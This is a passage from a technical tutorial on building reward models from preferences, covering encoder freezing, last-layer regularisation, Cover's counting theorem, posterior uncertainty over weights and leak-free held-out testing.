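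Yang and colleagues add that a large enough dataset reverses the out-of-distribution advantage, and their runs with 40,000 and 400,000 pairs support this. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) later reported results that complicate this finding. It trained Llama reward models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 400,000 pairs from the same collection. Each cell in the table gives the frozen encoder's accuracy first and the fine-tuned one's second. The last column is MT-Bench for the Gemma rows, which come from Yang and colleagues, and RewardBench for the Llama rows.

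| Encoder | Labelled pairs | In distribution | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench or RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 8,000 | 62.2 / 66.1 | 68.8 / 65.1 | 67.6 / 67.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 63.9 / 68.8 | 68.6 / 70.3 | 68.2 / 69.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 63.8 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 73.4 | 69.5 / 71.2 |
| Llama 3B | 400,000 | 63.0 / 68.3 | 67.5 / 76.1 | 70.5 / 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 400,000 | 66.6 / 69.3 | 77.5 / 76.0 | 74.9 / 74.1 |

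Freezing lowered in-distribution accuracy in every row of the table. With fifty times as many labels, the frozen Gemma model gained only 1.6 points on in-distribution comparisons, while the fine-tuned one gained 6. More labels couldn't help the frozen model much because the small network on top had already extracted all it could from Gemma's features.

The 8B model is the exception to the claim about large datasets. With 400,000 labels, its frozen version still scored 0.8 and 1.5 points higher on the two outside benchmarks, while freezing the 3B model lowered its HHH-Alignment score by 8.6 points. The larger model probably has better pretrained features, which would fit the condition that those features must be good. But nobody varied the quality of the encoder while holding everything else fixed, and the 8B model's small leads could easily be chance.

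Wang, Gan and colleagues also tried freezing much less of the network in reward models that read both answers and predict the letter of the better one. They froze only the embeddings, the table that turns each word or word fragment into its first list of numbers, and trained the rest. On RewardBench, this raised the 8B model's score from 80.0% to 82.6% but lowered the 3B model's from 78.8% to 76.8%. Both models lost about 1.5 points on in-distribution data. The researchers suggest that which parameters are frozen matters a great deal and that the embeddings may have been the wrong choice for the smaller model.

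*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) froze some of the lower layers of small language models, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, and searched over how many layers to freeze. It leaves the separate effect of freezing to future work, so a builder who wants to freeze half the network has little guidance beyond trial and error.

### Letting the encoder move a little

Instead of fixing some weights completely, a builder can discourage all of them from losing what they already represent. Yang and colleagues do this by keeping the language model's original output layer, the part that predicts the next word, alongside the new reward layer. Both read the same features. Training then minimises

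0.99 × (preference loss) + 0.01 × (text loss)

where the text loss, in the version that worked best, falls as the model gives the preferred answers higher probability. An update that ruins the features for writing text now has a cost, even if it helps to fit the preferences.

With 8,000 pairs, this scored 69.0% in distribution, 71.9% on HHH-Alignment and 69.8% on MT-Bench, better than both the frozen and the ordinary fine-tuned versions on all three. But whether the method helps seems to depend on the model. When Wang, Gan and colleagues used it as a baseline, it improved all three scores for the 8B model but lowered all three for the 3B model, whose HHH-Alignment score fell from 76.1% to 72.4%.

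*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) proposes a more direct restraint for reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels and are then applied to unfamiliar kinds of preference. Its method, ANCHOR, penalises the features for moving away from those of a frozen copy of the original model. Raising the penalty from zero to a very high value takes the method from ordinary fine-tuning to almost frozen features. The copy is used only during training, so it adds no compute when the finished reward model runs.

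### Adapting the encoder before freezing it

A builder can also reverse the two stages, training the encoder on a large set of preferences before freezing it and fitting a new last layer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* with Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They first used LoRA to train an ordinary reward model on 95,017 comparisons, then froze the encoder, including the LoRA changes, and discarded the reward layer.

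The second stage reads features from six of the network's layers, not just the last. From each layer it takes the values at the end of the answer and their average over the whole answer, for a total of 30,720 numbers with the 4B model and 49,152 with the 8B one. Five linear probes, each a separate last layer, use these numbers to score the answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. The reward is the average of the five scores. The probes learned from 18,800 answers that two other language models had scored on the same qualities. In a separate check, worsening an answer in one quality lowered the matching probe's score more than the other probes' scores.

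The researchers report the average over four benchmarks for the full method and for versions with one part changed.

| Version | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.02 | 68.06 |
| Encoder frozen without adapting it first | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| Features from the last layer only | 65.18 | 67.88 |
| One probe for the average score instead of five | 65.85 | 66.98 |
| Ordinary reward model from the first stage | 61.25 | 62.46 |

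Adapting the encoder first added 1.34 points at 4B and 2.06 at 8B. The second stage was the same with and without this step, so the test is fairly clean. The gains are modest for 95,017 preference comparisons, which suggests that the original features already contained most of the information the probes needed. Reading several layers helped less but needs no extra labels, so it is worth trying before unfreezing anything.

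The full method has a larger lead over the ordinary reward model, around five points, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing. The probes also had 94,000 extra scores from the two teacher models, while the ordinary model learned only which answer in each pair was better. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the lead to the combination of extra supervision and probes. Even the version without any adaptation beat the ordinary reward model by more than three points, so the teacher scores probably account for much of the difference. A clean test would train a new last layer on the same frozen features with preference labels alone, but their ablation does not include this test.

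### Retraining the last layer against misleading cues

An encoder can have the right features even when the reward on top relies on the wrong ones. In the first shooting game, the last layer put its weight on survival time, a spurious cue, which means it went with good play in the recordings but wasn't what the person wanted. The builder can freeze the encoder and refit only the last layer on a few comparisons where the cue and the true reward disagree, like the one with the idle play.

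Kirichenko and others found in 2022 and 2023 that this kind of last-layer retraining can make image classifiers much more robust. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites those results as a reason to freeze most of a reward model while a policy trains against it. The policy's answers drift during training, so a fixed reward model has to judge answers less and less like those it learned from, but retraining the whole model at every step would take too much compute.

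R2M freezes the reward model's language-model part and updates only the scoring layer and a small attention module. The attention module mixes the policy's internal features for each answer into the features that the scoring layer uses. The updates need no new human labels. For each prompt, the policy generates several answers, and R2M treats the one with the highest reward as preferred to the one with the lowest. Another term in the loss widens the gaps between rewards when the answers to a prompt all score about the same.

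They tested this on two tasks, using the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO for both. The dialogue column gives an 8B Llama policy's win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. The summary column gives how often a judge model preferred the policy's summary to the original one.

| Reward model during training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4 | 75.3 |
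| Retrained in full beforehand on labelled pairs | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Updating only the scoring layer helped in dialogue but hurt badly in summarisation. R2M helped in both, so its gains come mostly from the attention module and the policy features it takes as input. When Huang and colleagues replaced those features with random noise, the dialogue score fell to 25.4%, below the fixed reward model's score.

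R2M uses the same freezing as last-layer retraining, but without the supplied labels. Last-layer retraining works against a spurious cue because someone supplies comparisons in which the cue favours the worse answer. R2M's comparisons come from the reward model itself, so if the model overrates long answers, it will tend to prefer the longest one, and the update will strengthen the mistake. This doesn't seem to have happened with length, since the policy's dialogue answers were about 8% shorter with R2M than with the fixed reward. The reward model's accuracy on 1,024 labelled pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%, but that accuracy would not reveal reliance on a cue that is equally common in the test pairs.

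*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) built reward models for image captions with a linear last layer on frozen features. Retraining on verified outputs from the policy improved the choice of captions but lowered benchmark accuracy. A builder who compares frozen and fine-tuned rewards only by benchmark accuracy could therefore pick the wrong one.

### Choosing by labels, shift and encoder

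The evidence supports different choices for different amounts of data, though most of it comes from one or two experiments on language models. In the table, "shift" means that the reward will have to score behaviour unlike the labelled examples.

| Situation | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred labels | Freeze the encoder | Inferred from results with 500 or more pairs |
| About 8,000 labels, little shift | Fine-tune | Measured on Gemma 2B |
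| About 8,000 labels, large shift | Fine-tune with a text loss, and fit a frozen version to compare | Measured on Gemma 2B; the text loss later failed on a 3B model with more labels |
| 40,000 labels or more, small encoder | Fine-tune | Measured on Gemma 2B and, with 400,000 labels, on Llama 3B |
| 400,000 labels, 8B encoder, large shift | Try both | Measured once, with a small lead for freezing |
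| Few labels from the person, many from other people | Adapt on the other people's labels, freeze, then fit the last layer | Gain from adapting measured; use with few labels inferred |

The first row matters most to someone with few preferences and has the least direct support. The *Reusing Embeddings* experiments, in which stored features did well with few labels, used at least 500 pairs. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work on images in which a frozen encoder could outperform fine-tuning when there were very few examples, even without distribution shift. In that work, fine-tuning did better on all eleven datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. A comparison between two answers carries less information than a labelled image, so fine-tuning probably needs more examples to overtake a frozen encoder on preferences, but nobody has measured how many.

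Model size in the table is a rough stand-in for encoder quality, which a builder can't measure directly without the true reward. A better guide is to fit the last layer on a quarter of the labels, then half, then all of them, and measure accuracy each time on the same held-out preferences. If accuracy is still rising, more labels will probably help and the encoder can stay frozen. If it has levelled off well below the rate at which people agree with each other, as the frozen Gemma model's accuracy seems to have done, the encoder's features are more likely to be the problem than the number of labels. This check is an inference from those results, and it can only reveal weaknesses that the available labels cover.

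When the builder unfreezes the encoder, fitting the last layer first is a sensible default. The benefit was measured on images, and expecting it for reward models is an inference from the same gradient argument. This step adds almost no work, since the builder needs the frozen fit anyway for comparison.

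## Fitting the last layer when features outnumber preferences

Freezing the encoder protects its features, but the last layer can still overfit. Brown and colleagues fitted 64 last-layer weights to 66 preferences in their Atari experiments. The smallest training sets in *Reusing Embeddings* had 500 preferences, with 2,048 features for each answer. With that many more features than preferences, a last layer can often match every label even when the labels are random.

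### How many random labels a last layer can fit

For each pair, let x be the summed features of the preferred play minus those of the other play. A weight vector w fits the label when w·x > 0. The preferences are linearly separable if a single w fits all of them.

Each pair divides the space of possible weight vectors in two, along the plane where w·x = 0. The planes from N pairs all pass through the origin and cut the space into regions. Every w in a region gives the same N labels, so the number of regions is the number of labelings that some w can fit. With two features and three pairs, the planes are three lines through the origin, which make six sectors, so the last layer can fit six of the eight possible labelings.

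Adding one more pair adds one more plane. It splits some of the old regions, and the number it splits equals the number of regions that the old planes mark out on the new plane, which has one dimension fewer. If C(N, d) is the count for N pairs and d features, then C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1). Unrolling this, as Orhan (2014) does in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives

C(N, d) = 2 × [ binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, d−1) ]

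where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Ludwig Schläfli first proved the general result in the 19th century, according to Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*. It usually carries the name of Thomas Cover, who applied it to learning machines. The formula requires the vectors x to be in general position, which means that any d of them are linearly independent. The shooting game fails this condition. Its three differences in hits and time all lie on one line, so a last layer can fit only two of the eight labelings.

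If every label is a fair coin toss, all 2^N labelings are equally likely, and the chance of a perfect fit is C(N, d)/2^N. This equals the chance of getting at most d−1 heads in N−1 tosses. With 64 features, the chance of a perfect fit falls quickly once there are more than about two pairs per feature.

| Independent pairs | Chance of a perfect fit to random labels | Chance that a new pair is ambiguous, given a perfect fit |
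|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 128 | 50% | 86% |
| 150 | 4% | 69% |
| 200 | about 1 in 8 million | 45% |

The last column uses an argument from Cover's *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964). Cover calls a new point ambiguous if weight vectors that fit the training labels can put it on either side of the boundary. For preferences, this means the labels don't determine which of two new plays the reward ranks higher. The probability of ambiguity is C(N, d−1)/C(N, d), which stays high even when a perfect fit to random labels has become rare.

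The reward may still rank an ambiguous pair correctly. Cover's analysis leaves out any tendency of the training procedure to choose a sensible w among those that fit, and real features often group good behaviour together. In *Reusing Embeddings*, rewards trained on 500 pairs could match a fine-tuned language model, even though a linear layer on 2,048 features in general position can fit any labeling of 500 pairs. A last layer that can fit noise may still have learned something about the preferences, but you can't tell whether it has from its training accuracy.

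### When the labels carry signal

A perfect fit is more likely with real labels than with coin tosses. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended the count to labels drawn from a logistic model, which for preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. They assume Gaussian feature differences and let the number of features and the number of pairs grow in a fixed ratio. They measure signal by γ, the standard deviation of the true difference in return across pairs.

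For balanced labels, the boundary is

h(γ) = the minimum over t of E[ max(tV − Z, 0)² ]

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and V is the size of the true difference in return divided by γ, positive when the rater picks the truly better play and negative otherwise. The labels are almost certainly separable if the ratio of features to pairs is above h(γ), and almost certainly not if it is below. In simulations with 4,000 observations, the change happened at the ratio given by the formula.

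With γ = 0, the formula gives one half, which is Cover's two pairs per feature. With γ = 3, a rater picks the truly better play about 84% of the time, and the boundary is roughly 0.27. With 64 features, the preferences then usually stay separable until there are about 235 of them, though with so few pairs the change to inseparable is gradual. As γ grows, the number of pairs per feature needed to make the labels inseparable grows without limit, because a rater who never makes a mistake always gives separable labels if the true reward is linear in the features. A very careful rater is therefore likely to produce a perfect fit, as is a small set of noisy labels.

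Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, give a version that holds for any number of pairs. For Gaussian features, the number of pairs needed to avoid separability is proportional to the signal strength times the number of features, up to constants they do not compute. They show that for some other feature distributions, even ones without heavy tails, the number needed can grow exponentially with the signal strength.

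A builder can test for separability with a linear program that Candès and Sur also use. The program maximises the sum of w·x over all pairs, while requiring that w·x ≥ 0 for every pair and that every weight lies between −1 and 1. If the maximum is above zero, the preferences are separable, or nearly so in a sense explained below.

### Weights that never stop growing

Ordinary logistic regression minimizes the sum over pairs of log(1 + exp(−w·x)). On separable preferences this loss has no minimum, because scaling up a w that fits every label always brings the loss closer to zero without reaching it. In the shooting game, the reward based on hits alone has a loss of 0.068 on the three labels. Doubling the weight lowers the loss to 0.0028, and multiplying the original weight by ten lowers it to about 10⁻¹³.

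Increasing all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, but it pushes the predicted probabilities toward 0 or 1, even for pairs the labels give little information about. The size of the reward also matters when a policy is trained to balance it against a penalty, such as one for drifting from the original language model.

A single weight can grow without limit even when the labels as a whole conflict. Suppose only two of 300 pairs differ in the number of friendly ships hit, and the person prefers the play with fewer hits both times. Making that weight more negative improves the fit to both pairs and doesn't affect the other 298, so training keeps lowering it however noisy the other labels are. Statisticians call this quasi-complete separation, and the linear program detects it too. It is a particular risk with features that record rare events, including the dangerous events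 a builder may care about most.

Even when the fit without a penalty has a finite solution, its weights can be misleading if the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) shows that these weights are too large on average and vary more from one dataset to another than textbook formulas predict.

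### Twelve ranked plays are fewer data than 66 pairs

Cover's count assumes independent pairs, but preferences often come from a ranking. Ranking twelve plays gives 66 pairs, and the 11 pairs of neighbouring plays imply the rest. The feature differences are also dependent, because the difference between plays 1 and 3 is the difference between 1 and 2 plus the difference between 2 and 3. All 66 differences therefore lie in a space of at most 11 dimensions.

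If the summed features of the twelve plays are linearly independent, a 64-weight last layer can rank them in any order. For any returns r₁ to r₁₂, the conditions w·Φ(τᵢ) = rᵢ are twelve independent equations in 64 unknowns, so they always have a solution, with 52 dimensions left over. Some w therefore gets all 66 pairs right for each of the 12! (about 479 million) possible orderings, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the ranking reflects anything in the features.

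*The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) counts the rankings that a weighted average of d numerical attributes can produce. If the n items have no special alignments, every ranking is possible once d is at least n − 1. With 64 features, a linear reward can therefore fit any ranking of up to 65 plays, and 65 plays make 2,080 pairs. By contrast, when the pairs were independent and the labels random, 200 pairs were enough to make a perfect fit extremely unlikely.

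For smaller d, Cover gives the chance that some weighting produces a random ordering. It equals the chance of at most d − 1 tails when n − 2 coins land heads with probabilities 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/n. For twelve plays this gives:

| Features | Chance that a random ranking of twelve plays can be fitted |
|---|---|
| 11 or more | 100% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 7 | 6% |
| 6 | 1% |

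A perfect fit to twelve ranked plays therefore becomes informative at about six features.

Small grid-world experiments by Brown and colleagues show a similar pattern. The true reward depended on four features, and the learner received random plays ranked without error. On average, the learned policy's return fell short of the best possible policy's by 1.78 with two ranked plays, 0.42 with five, 0.019 with ten and 0.006 with twenty. The largest proportional drop was between five and ten plays. By Cover's count, four features in general position can produce every ordering of five plays, but only about one in 200 orderings of ten.

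Counting excerpts makes the overstatement worse. To train their Atari encoder, Brown and colleagues drew 60,000 pairs of short excerpts from the twelve plays in most games, and labelled each pair by the ranks of the plays it came from. The excerpts expose the encoder to many different screens but add no new judgments.

To check for overfitting, a builder can shuffle the order of the twelve plays, derive the 66 labels from the new order and refit. Shuffling the labels directly is misleading, because only about six in a trillion labelings of the 66 pairs describe a ranking. Random labels nearly always contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no reward can fit with any number of features. The last layer would fail to fit them and look safely constrained even if it could overfit.

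The counts guarantee only that some w fits the preferences, and it may need very large weights. Summed features tend to grow with the length of a play, so twelve sums can point in almost the same direction even if they are linearly independent. To fit an ordering that goes against this common trend, w then has to magnify tiny differences between plays. Limiting the size of the weights rules out many of these fits.

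### Penalising large weights

The usual limit is a squared penalty. The builder chooses the w that minimises

J(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−w·x)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the pairs and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For any λ above zero there is exactly one solution, and it is finite even on separable preferences. Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = (1/λ) Σ (1 − p) x

where p is the probability the fitted reward gives to the person's actual choice. The solution is a weighted sum of the feature differences, and the pairs it predicts least well count most. In any direction in which no pair differs, the weight is zero. The penalty treats an untested feature as irrelevant, which is a reasonable default for thousands of meaningless features but a bad one for friendly fire.

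In the shooting game, with time in units of ten seconds and λ = 1, the solution gives hits and time a weight of 0.41 each. Any split of the total weight between them would fit the labels equally well, so the penalty makes the two weights equal. The idle play then has a return of 4.1, the same as B.

The solution also depends on the units. If we measure time in single seconds, the three differences become (3, 30), (4, 40) and (7, 70), and the solution puts ten times as much weight on a second as on a hit. The idle play now ranks above C, the best play, although the recordings and labels are the same. The builder should therefore rescale the features to a similar spread before fitting, preferably measuring the spread on unlabelled recordings that include unusual behaviour.

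Cross-validation is the usual way to choose λ:

1. Set one play aside. With twelve ranked plays, this leaves 55 pairs among the other eleven.
2. Fit w to the 55 pairs for each λ on a grid, for example 0.001, 0.01 and so on up to 1,000.
3. Compute the loss, without the penalty, on the eleven pairs that include the missing play.
4. Repeat for each play, add up the losses and choose the λ with the lowest total.
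5. Refit on all 66 pairs with that λ.

The builder should set aside whole plays rather than single pairs, because the remaining pairs would usually imply the answer to a missing one. The loss on the plays set aside is a better criterion for choosing λ than accuracy, which ignores how confident the predictions are. With twelve plays the total loss is still noisy, so if several values of λ do about equally well, the largest is the cautious choice.

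### Other ways to limit the fit

**Fewer features.** A builder can compress the encoder's output before fitting the last layer, for instance by keeping the few combinations of features that vary most across unlabelled recordings. For twelve ranked plays, the table above suggests keeping about six. The combinations that vary most are not always the ones people care about, so compression can create a lost feature. Choosing features for their meaning is safer when possible, as with the 20 named qualities that Thonet and colleagues obtained from a language model.

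**Early stopping.** The builder starts from w = 0, trains by gradient descent, measures the loss on plays set aside and stops when that loss begins to rise. Like the squared penalty, this keeps the weights small and leaves untested directions at zero. On separable preferences, the weights grow without limit, roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so the optimiser can't be run to convergence. With a single pair whose feature difference is 1, and small steps of fixed size, the weight is about 4.6 when the total step length reaches 100 and 6.9 when it reaches 1,000. Because growth is this slow, the exact stopping point matters less than it might seem.

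**A fixed norm.** The builder can also require ‖w‖ = 1 and search only over directions. This stops the norm from growing, but the scale of the features then determines how confident the predictions are. The builder can compensate with the Bradley-Terry constant β, which, like λ, has to be chosen. Brown and colleagues used β = 50 in the grid worlds, where each play lasted 20 steps, and β = 1 in the Atari games, where they summed the features over much longer plays.

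Each of these methods returns a single reward. When many weightings fit the labels, it also helps to know how much their rewards for a new play differ.

### How uncertain the reward is

The penalised objective J(w) is also the negative log posterior, up to an additive constant, if the builder's prior belief about each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The penalised solution ŵ is then the posterior's peak.

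The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on ŵ that has the same curvature at the peak. Differentiating J twice gives the curvature matrix

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The posterior covariance of the weights is approximately H⁻¹. Because the reward is linear in w, the uncertainty about a new input follows directly:

- The return of a play τ has mean ŵ·Φ(τ) and variance Φ(τ)ᵀ H⁻¹ Φ(τ).
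- The difference in return between two plays, with feature difference x, has mean ŵ·x and variance xᵀ H⁻¹ x.

A language model's answers are usually compared with other answers to the same prompt, so the useful variance is that of the difference between their rewards. With 64 features, H is a 64 by 64 matrix, which a laptop can invert almost instantly.

Each label adds a term to H in the direction of its feature difference, which lowers the variance in that direction. A direction that no pair tests keeps its prior variance of 1/λ. In the shooting game with λ = 1, the idle play and B both have a mean return of 4.1, but the standard deviation is 8.0 for the idle play and only 3.6 for B. The difference between their returns has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 7.1. The single fitted reward gives the two plays equal scores, but the posterior is so wide that there is almost no basis for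 ranking the idle play.

The Laplace approximation is crude when the preferences are separable, because it fits a symmetric normal distribution to a lopsided posterior. The posterior falls off steeply towards weights that contradict the labels and slowly towards larger weights that fit them. In the shooting game, the approximation gives a 13% chance that the weights rank A above C, which contradicts the label, while integrating the exact posterior gives about 1%.

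Without the penalty, the inverse curvature can err in the opposite direction. The results of Zhao and colleagues imply that it understates how much the fitted weights vary when there are many features.

### Choosing pairs that are informative about the weights

The same matrix can also be used to choose the next comparison. A new label adds p(1 − p) x xᵀ to H, which multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of plausible weights, so a good comparison has a large p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the current reward predicts that either option is equally likely to be preferred, and xᵀH⁻¹x is the variance of the difference in return.

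| Candidate pair | Predicted chance of the first | Standard deviation of the difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or idle | 50% | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Idle or A | 92% | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| C or idle | 96% | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| C or A, asked again | 99.7% | 5.1 | 0.08 |

Asking the person to compare B with the idle play scores about 150 times higher than asking about A and C again. If the person prefers B, the weight on hits rises from 0.41 to 0.69, and the weight on ten seconds of survival falls from 0.41 to 0.13. This one label lowers the idle play's return to 1.3, below A's 1.6, which corrects the ranking.

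For a larger collection, the builder computes the score for every candidate pair, asks about the highest-scoring pair, refits w and H, and repeats. A builder who asks for several labels at once should update H after choosing each pair, or the batch will contain near-copies of one question. Candidates should include behaviour unlike the existing recordings, such as the idle play. When Brown and colleagues added two such plays to their ranking in Breakout, the posterior changed substantially.

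The score assumes that the person answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. Two plays can differ greatly in their features because one is corrupted or bizarre, and a person may have no clear preference between them, so an option to skip the question is useful.

### Sampling the weights

Instead of approximating the posterior, Brown and colleagues draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time at more probable weights. Their version fixes the norm of w at 1 and works as follows:

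1. Run the frozen encoder once on each play and store the summed features Φ(τ).
2. Start from a random w of length 1.
3. Propose a new vector by adding Gaussian noise to every weight and rescaling the result to length 1.
4. Compute the likelihood of the preferences under the proposal, which is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all 66 labels, and multiply it by the prior.
5. Divide this by the same quantity for the current w, and draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the ratio, move to the proposal. Otherwise stay at the current w and record it again.
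6. Return to step 3.

A better-fitting proposal has a ratio above 1, so the walk always accepts it. The walk sometimes accepts a worse one too, so it explores the range of vectors that are plausible given the labels instead of staying at the best-fitting one. The ratio needs no further correction, because the chance of proposing one vector from another depends only on the angle between them, so it is the same in both directions.

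If the walk in the shooting game is at w = (1, 0), with all the weight on hits, it accepts a proposal of (0, 1), with all the weight on time, because the two have exactly the same likelihood. A proposal of (0.8, −0.6) still ranks A, B and C correctly but with smaller gaps, so its ratio is 0.38. Real proposals are much smaller steps than these. Over a long run, half of the sampled rewards rank the idle play above B and half rank it below.

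To estimate the uncertainty about a play's return, the builder multiplies the play's summed features by every sampled w, which gives a list of possible returns. The 5% lower bound, called 0.05-VaR in the papers, is the return that the play exceeds under 95% of the sampled rewards. In the shooting game, the idle play and B both average about 5.1, but the lower bound is about −4.4 for the idle play and 1.5 for B. For a policy, the builder uses the policy's average summed features instead.

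Each step needs only the stored sums, so a laptop can draw 100,000 samples in five minutes. For the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps. They discarded the first 5,000, which still depended on the starting point, and kept every twentieth sample after that because neighbouring samples are nearly identical. This left 9,750 weight vectors. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight in every game except Seaquest, where it was 0.05.

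With 64 weights, noise of 0.005 per weight moves w by about 0.04 per step, or a little over two degrees. Even if it accepts every proposal, a random walk needs more than 600 steps of this size to travel a distance of 1, so the 200,000 steps contain at most a few hundred effectively independent samples from the posterior. That may be plenty for estimating an average, but a 5% lower bound depends on the rarer samples. Running several walks from different starting points and comparing their bounds would test this with little compute.

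The prior treats all directions of w as equally likely, except that it rules out any that give the lowest-ranked play a negative return. This excludes half of all directions, including many rewards that penalize the player for each time step, which could be the correct ones in a game where speed matters. Brown and colleagues added the condition so that the rewards would work well in reinforcement learning, and describe it as only shifting the range of returns, but their reward has no constant term to shift.

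### Uncertainty that neither posterior includes

Both the Laplace posterior and the sampled one describe uncertainty about w, with the encoder taken as known. If the encoder has lost a feature, the posterior can give a wrong answer with no uncertainty. With the encoder that blends hits and time into one feature, the feature difference between B and the idle play is zero, so the posterior difference in return is exactly 0 with a variance of 0. The encoder with separate features gave a standard deviation of 7.1. Under the blended encoder, the pair's score for choosing questions is also zero, so the procedure would never select the pair that could reveal the problem.

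The same labels may also have trained the encoder, as they did in the Atari experiments. There, training on the ranking shaped the features so that some weighted sum of them would reproduce it, and the sampler then used that agreement as new evidence. This probably makes the posterior too narrow, though Brown and colleagues don't measure by how much.

A builder can avoid the double counting by training the encoder on one set of ranked plays and fitting the last layer on another. Splitting twelve plays evenly, however, leaves six for the last layer, which make only 15 pairs. The builder can avoid double counting without setting aside any labels by using features from a language model, from other people's preferences, or from prediction tasks that don't use the ranking, although prediction tasks alone worked badly in Atari.

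Another option is to train several encoders from different random starting weights, sample a posterior for each, and compare their returns for the same new play on a common scale. If the returns differ by more than the spread within the individual posteriors can explain, the choice of encoder adds uncertainty that those posteriors don't include. Agreement is weaker evidence, because encoders trained on the same recordings can all lose the same feature.

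## Testing on held-out preferences, and why a high score is not enough

The posterior describes the uncertainty that the training labels leave in the weights. To find out whether the reward predicts new choices, the builder keeps some preferences out of training and counts how many of them the reward gets right. This held-out accuracy needs no policy and no true reward, so it is the cheapest test and usually the first. The procedure is:

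1. Divide the plays, prompts or people into training, validation and test groups before forming any pairs.
2. Train the encoder, if it learns from this data at all, and fit the last layer using the training group only. Use the validation group to choose λ and other settings.
3. Count the share of test pairs that the finished reward ranks correctly.
4. Repeat everything with shuffled labels, as a control.
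5. Refit on a quarter, half and all of the training group, and plot test accuracy against the number of labels.

### Keeping the test group separate

Splitting by pair can give a high score to a worthless reward. Suppose someone ranks twelve plays at random, and the builder tests the reward by leaving out one pair at a time. For the 55 pairs that are not neighbours in the ranking, the other labels imply the answer, so a last layer with 64 features usually gets them right. It gets half of the 11 neighbouring pairs right by luck. Held-out accuracy therefore averages 92%, even though the labels are random.

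If the builder splits by play instead, eight training plays make 28 pairs and four test plays make 6. In a random ranking, the order of the training plays is unrelated to the order of the test plays, so accuracy on those 6 pairs averages 50%. The other 32 pairs each combine a training play with a test play, and their chance level is higher. If one play of twelve is left out of training, a reward that places it near the middle gets up to 73% of its eleven pairs right on average, even if the ranking is random. Cross-validation on such pairs still works for choosing λ, but a builder shouldn't compare the resulting accuracy with 50%.

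For a language model, all pairs from one prompt belong in the same group, because a reward trained on one answer to a prompt has an advantage when scoring the others. The number of prompts also matters. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards learned from numerical ratings of several answers per prompt. When the learner picks from a finite set of candidate rewards, one part of the paper's error bound shrinks as the total number of answers grows, but another shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. For linear rewards fitted to differences between answers, the total number of answers matters most, but only once there are enough prompts. If the reward has to work for people who gave no training labels, the test group should consist of such people.

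The test items must also stay out of the encoder's training. Brown and colleagues trained their Atari encoder on excerpts from all twelve ranked plays. If a builder then fitted the last layer on eight of those plays and tested it on the other four, the features would already reflect the order of the four. Training the encoder on tasks such as reconstructing frames leaks less because these tasks use no labels, but the features will still suit the test recordings better than new recordings. Builders often can't know whether a borrowed language model was trained on public comparisons, so a few dozen fresh pairs are a safer test.

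Shuffling the labels detects both kinds of leak. For a ranking, the builder again shuffles the order of the plays instead of individual labels, and repeats every step, including any encoder training. For unrelated pairs, the builder tosses a coin to decide which option counts as preferred. Over twenty or so shuffles, accuracy on pairs of two test plays should average about 50%. A clearly higher average means that information about the test labels is reaching the reward.

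### How precise the score is

Suppose a reward ranks 40 of 50 independent test pairs correctly. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 11 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. At the same accuracy, the margin falls to 5.5 points with 200 pairs and 2.5 points with 1,000. The formula breaks down near 100%. If a reward ranks all 50 pairs correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true error rate could still be nearly 6%.

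The best way to compare two rewards is to test them on the same pairs and look only at the pairs where they disagree. If they score 84% and 76% on 50 pairs and disagree on ten, the first is right on seven of those ten and the second on three. Ten flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

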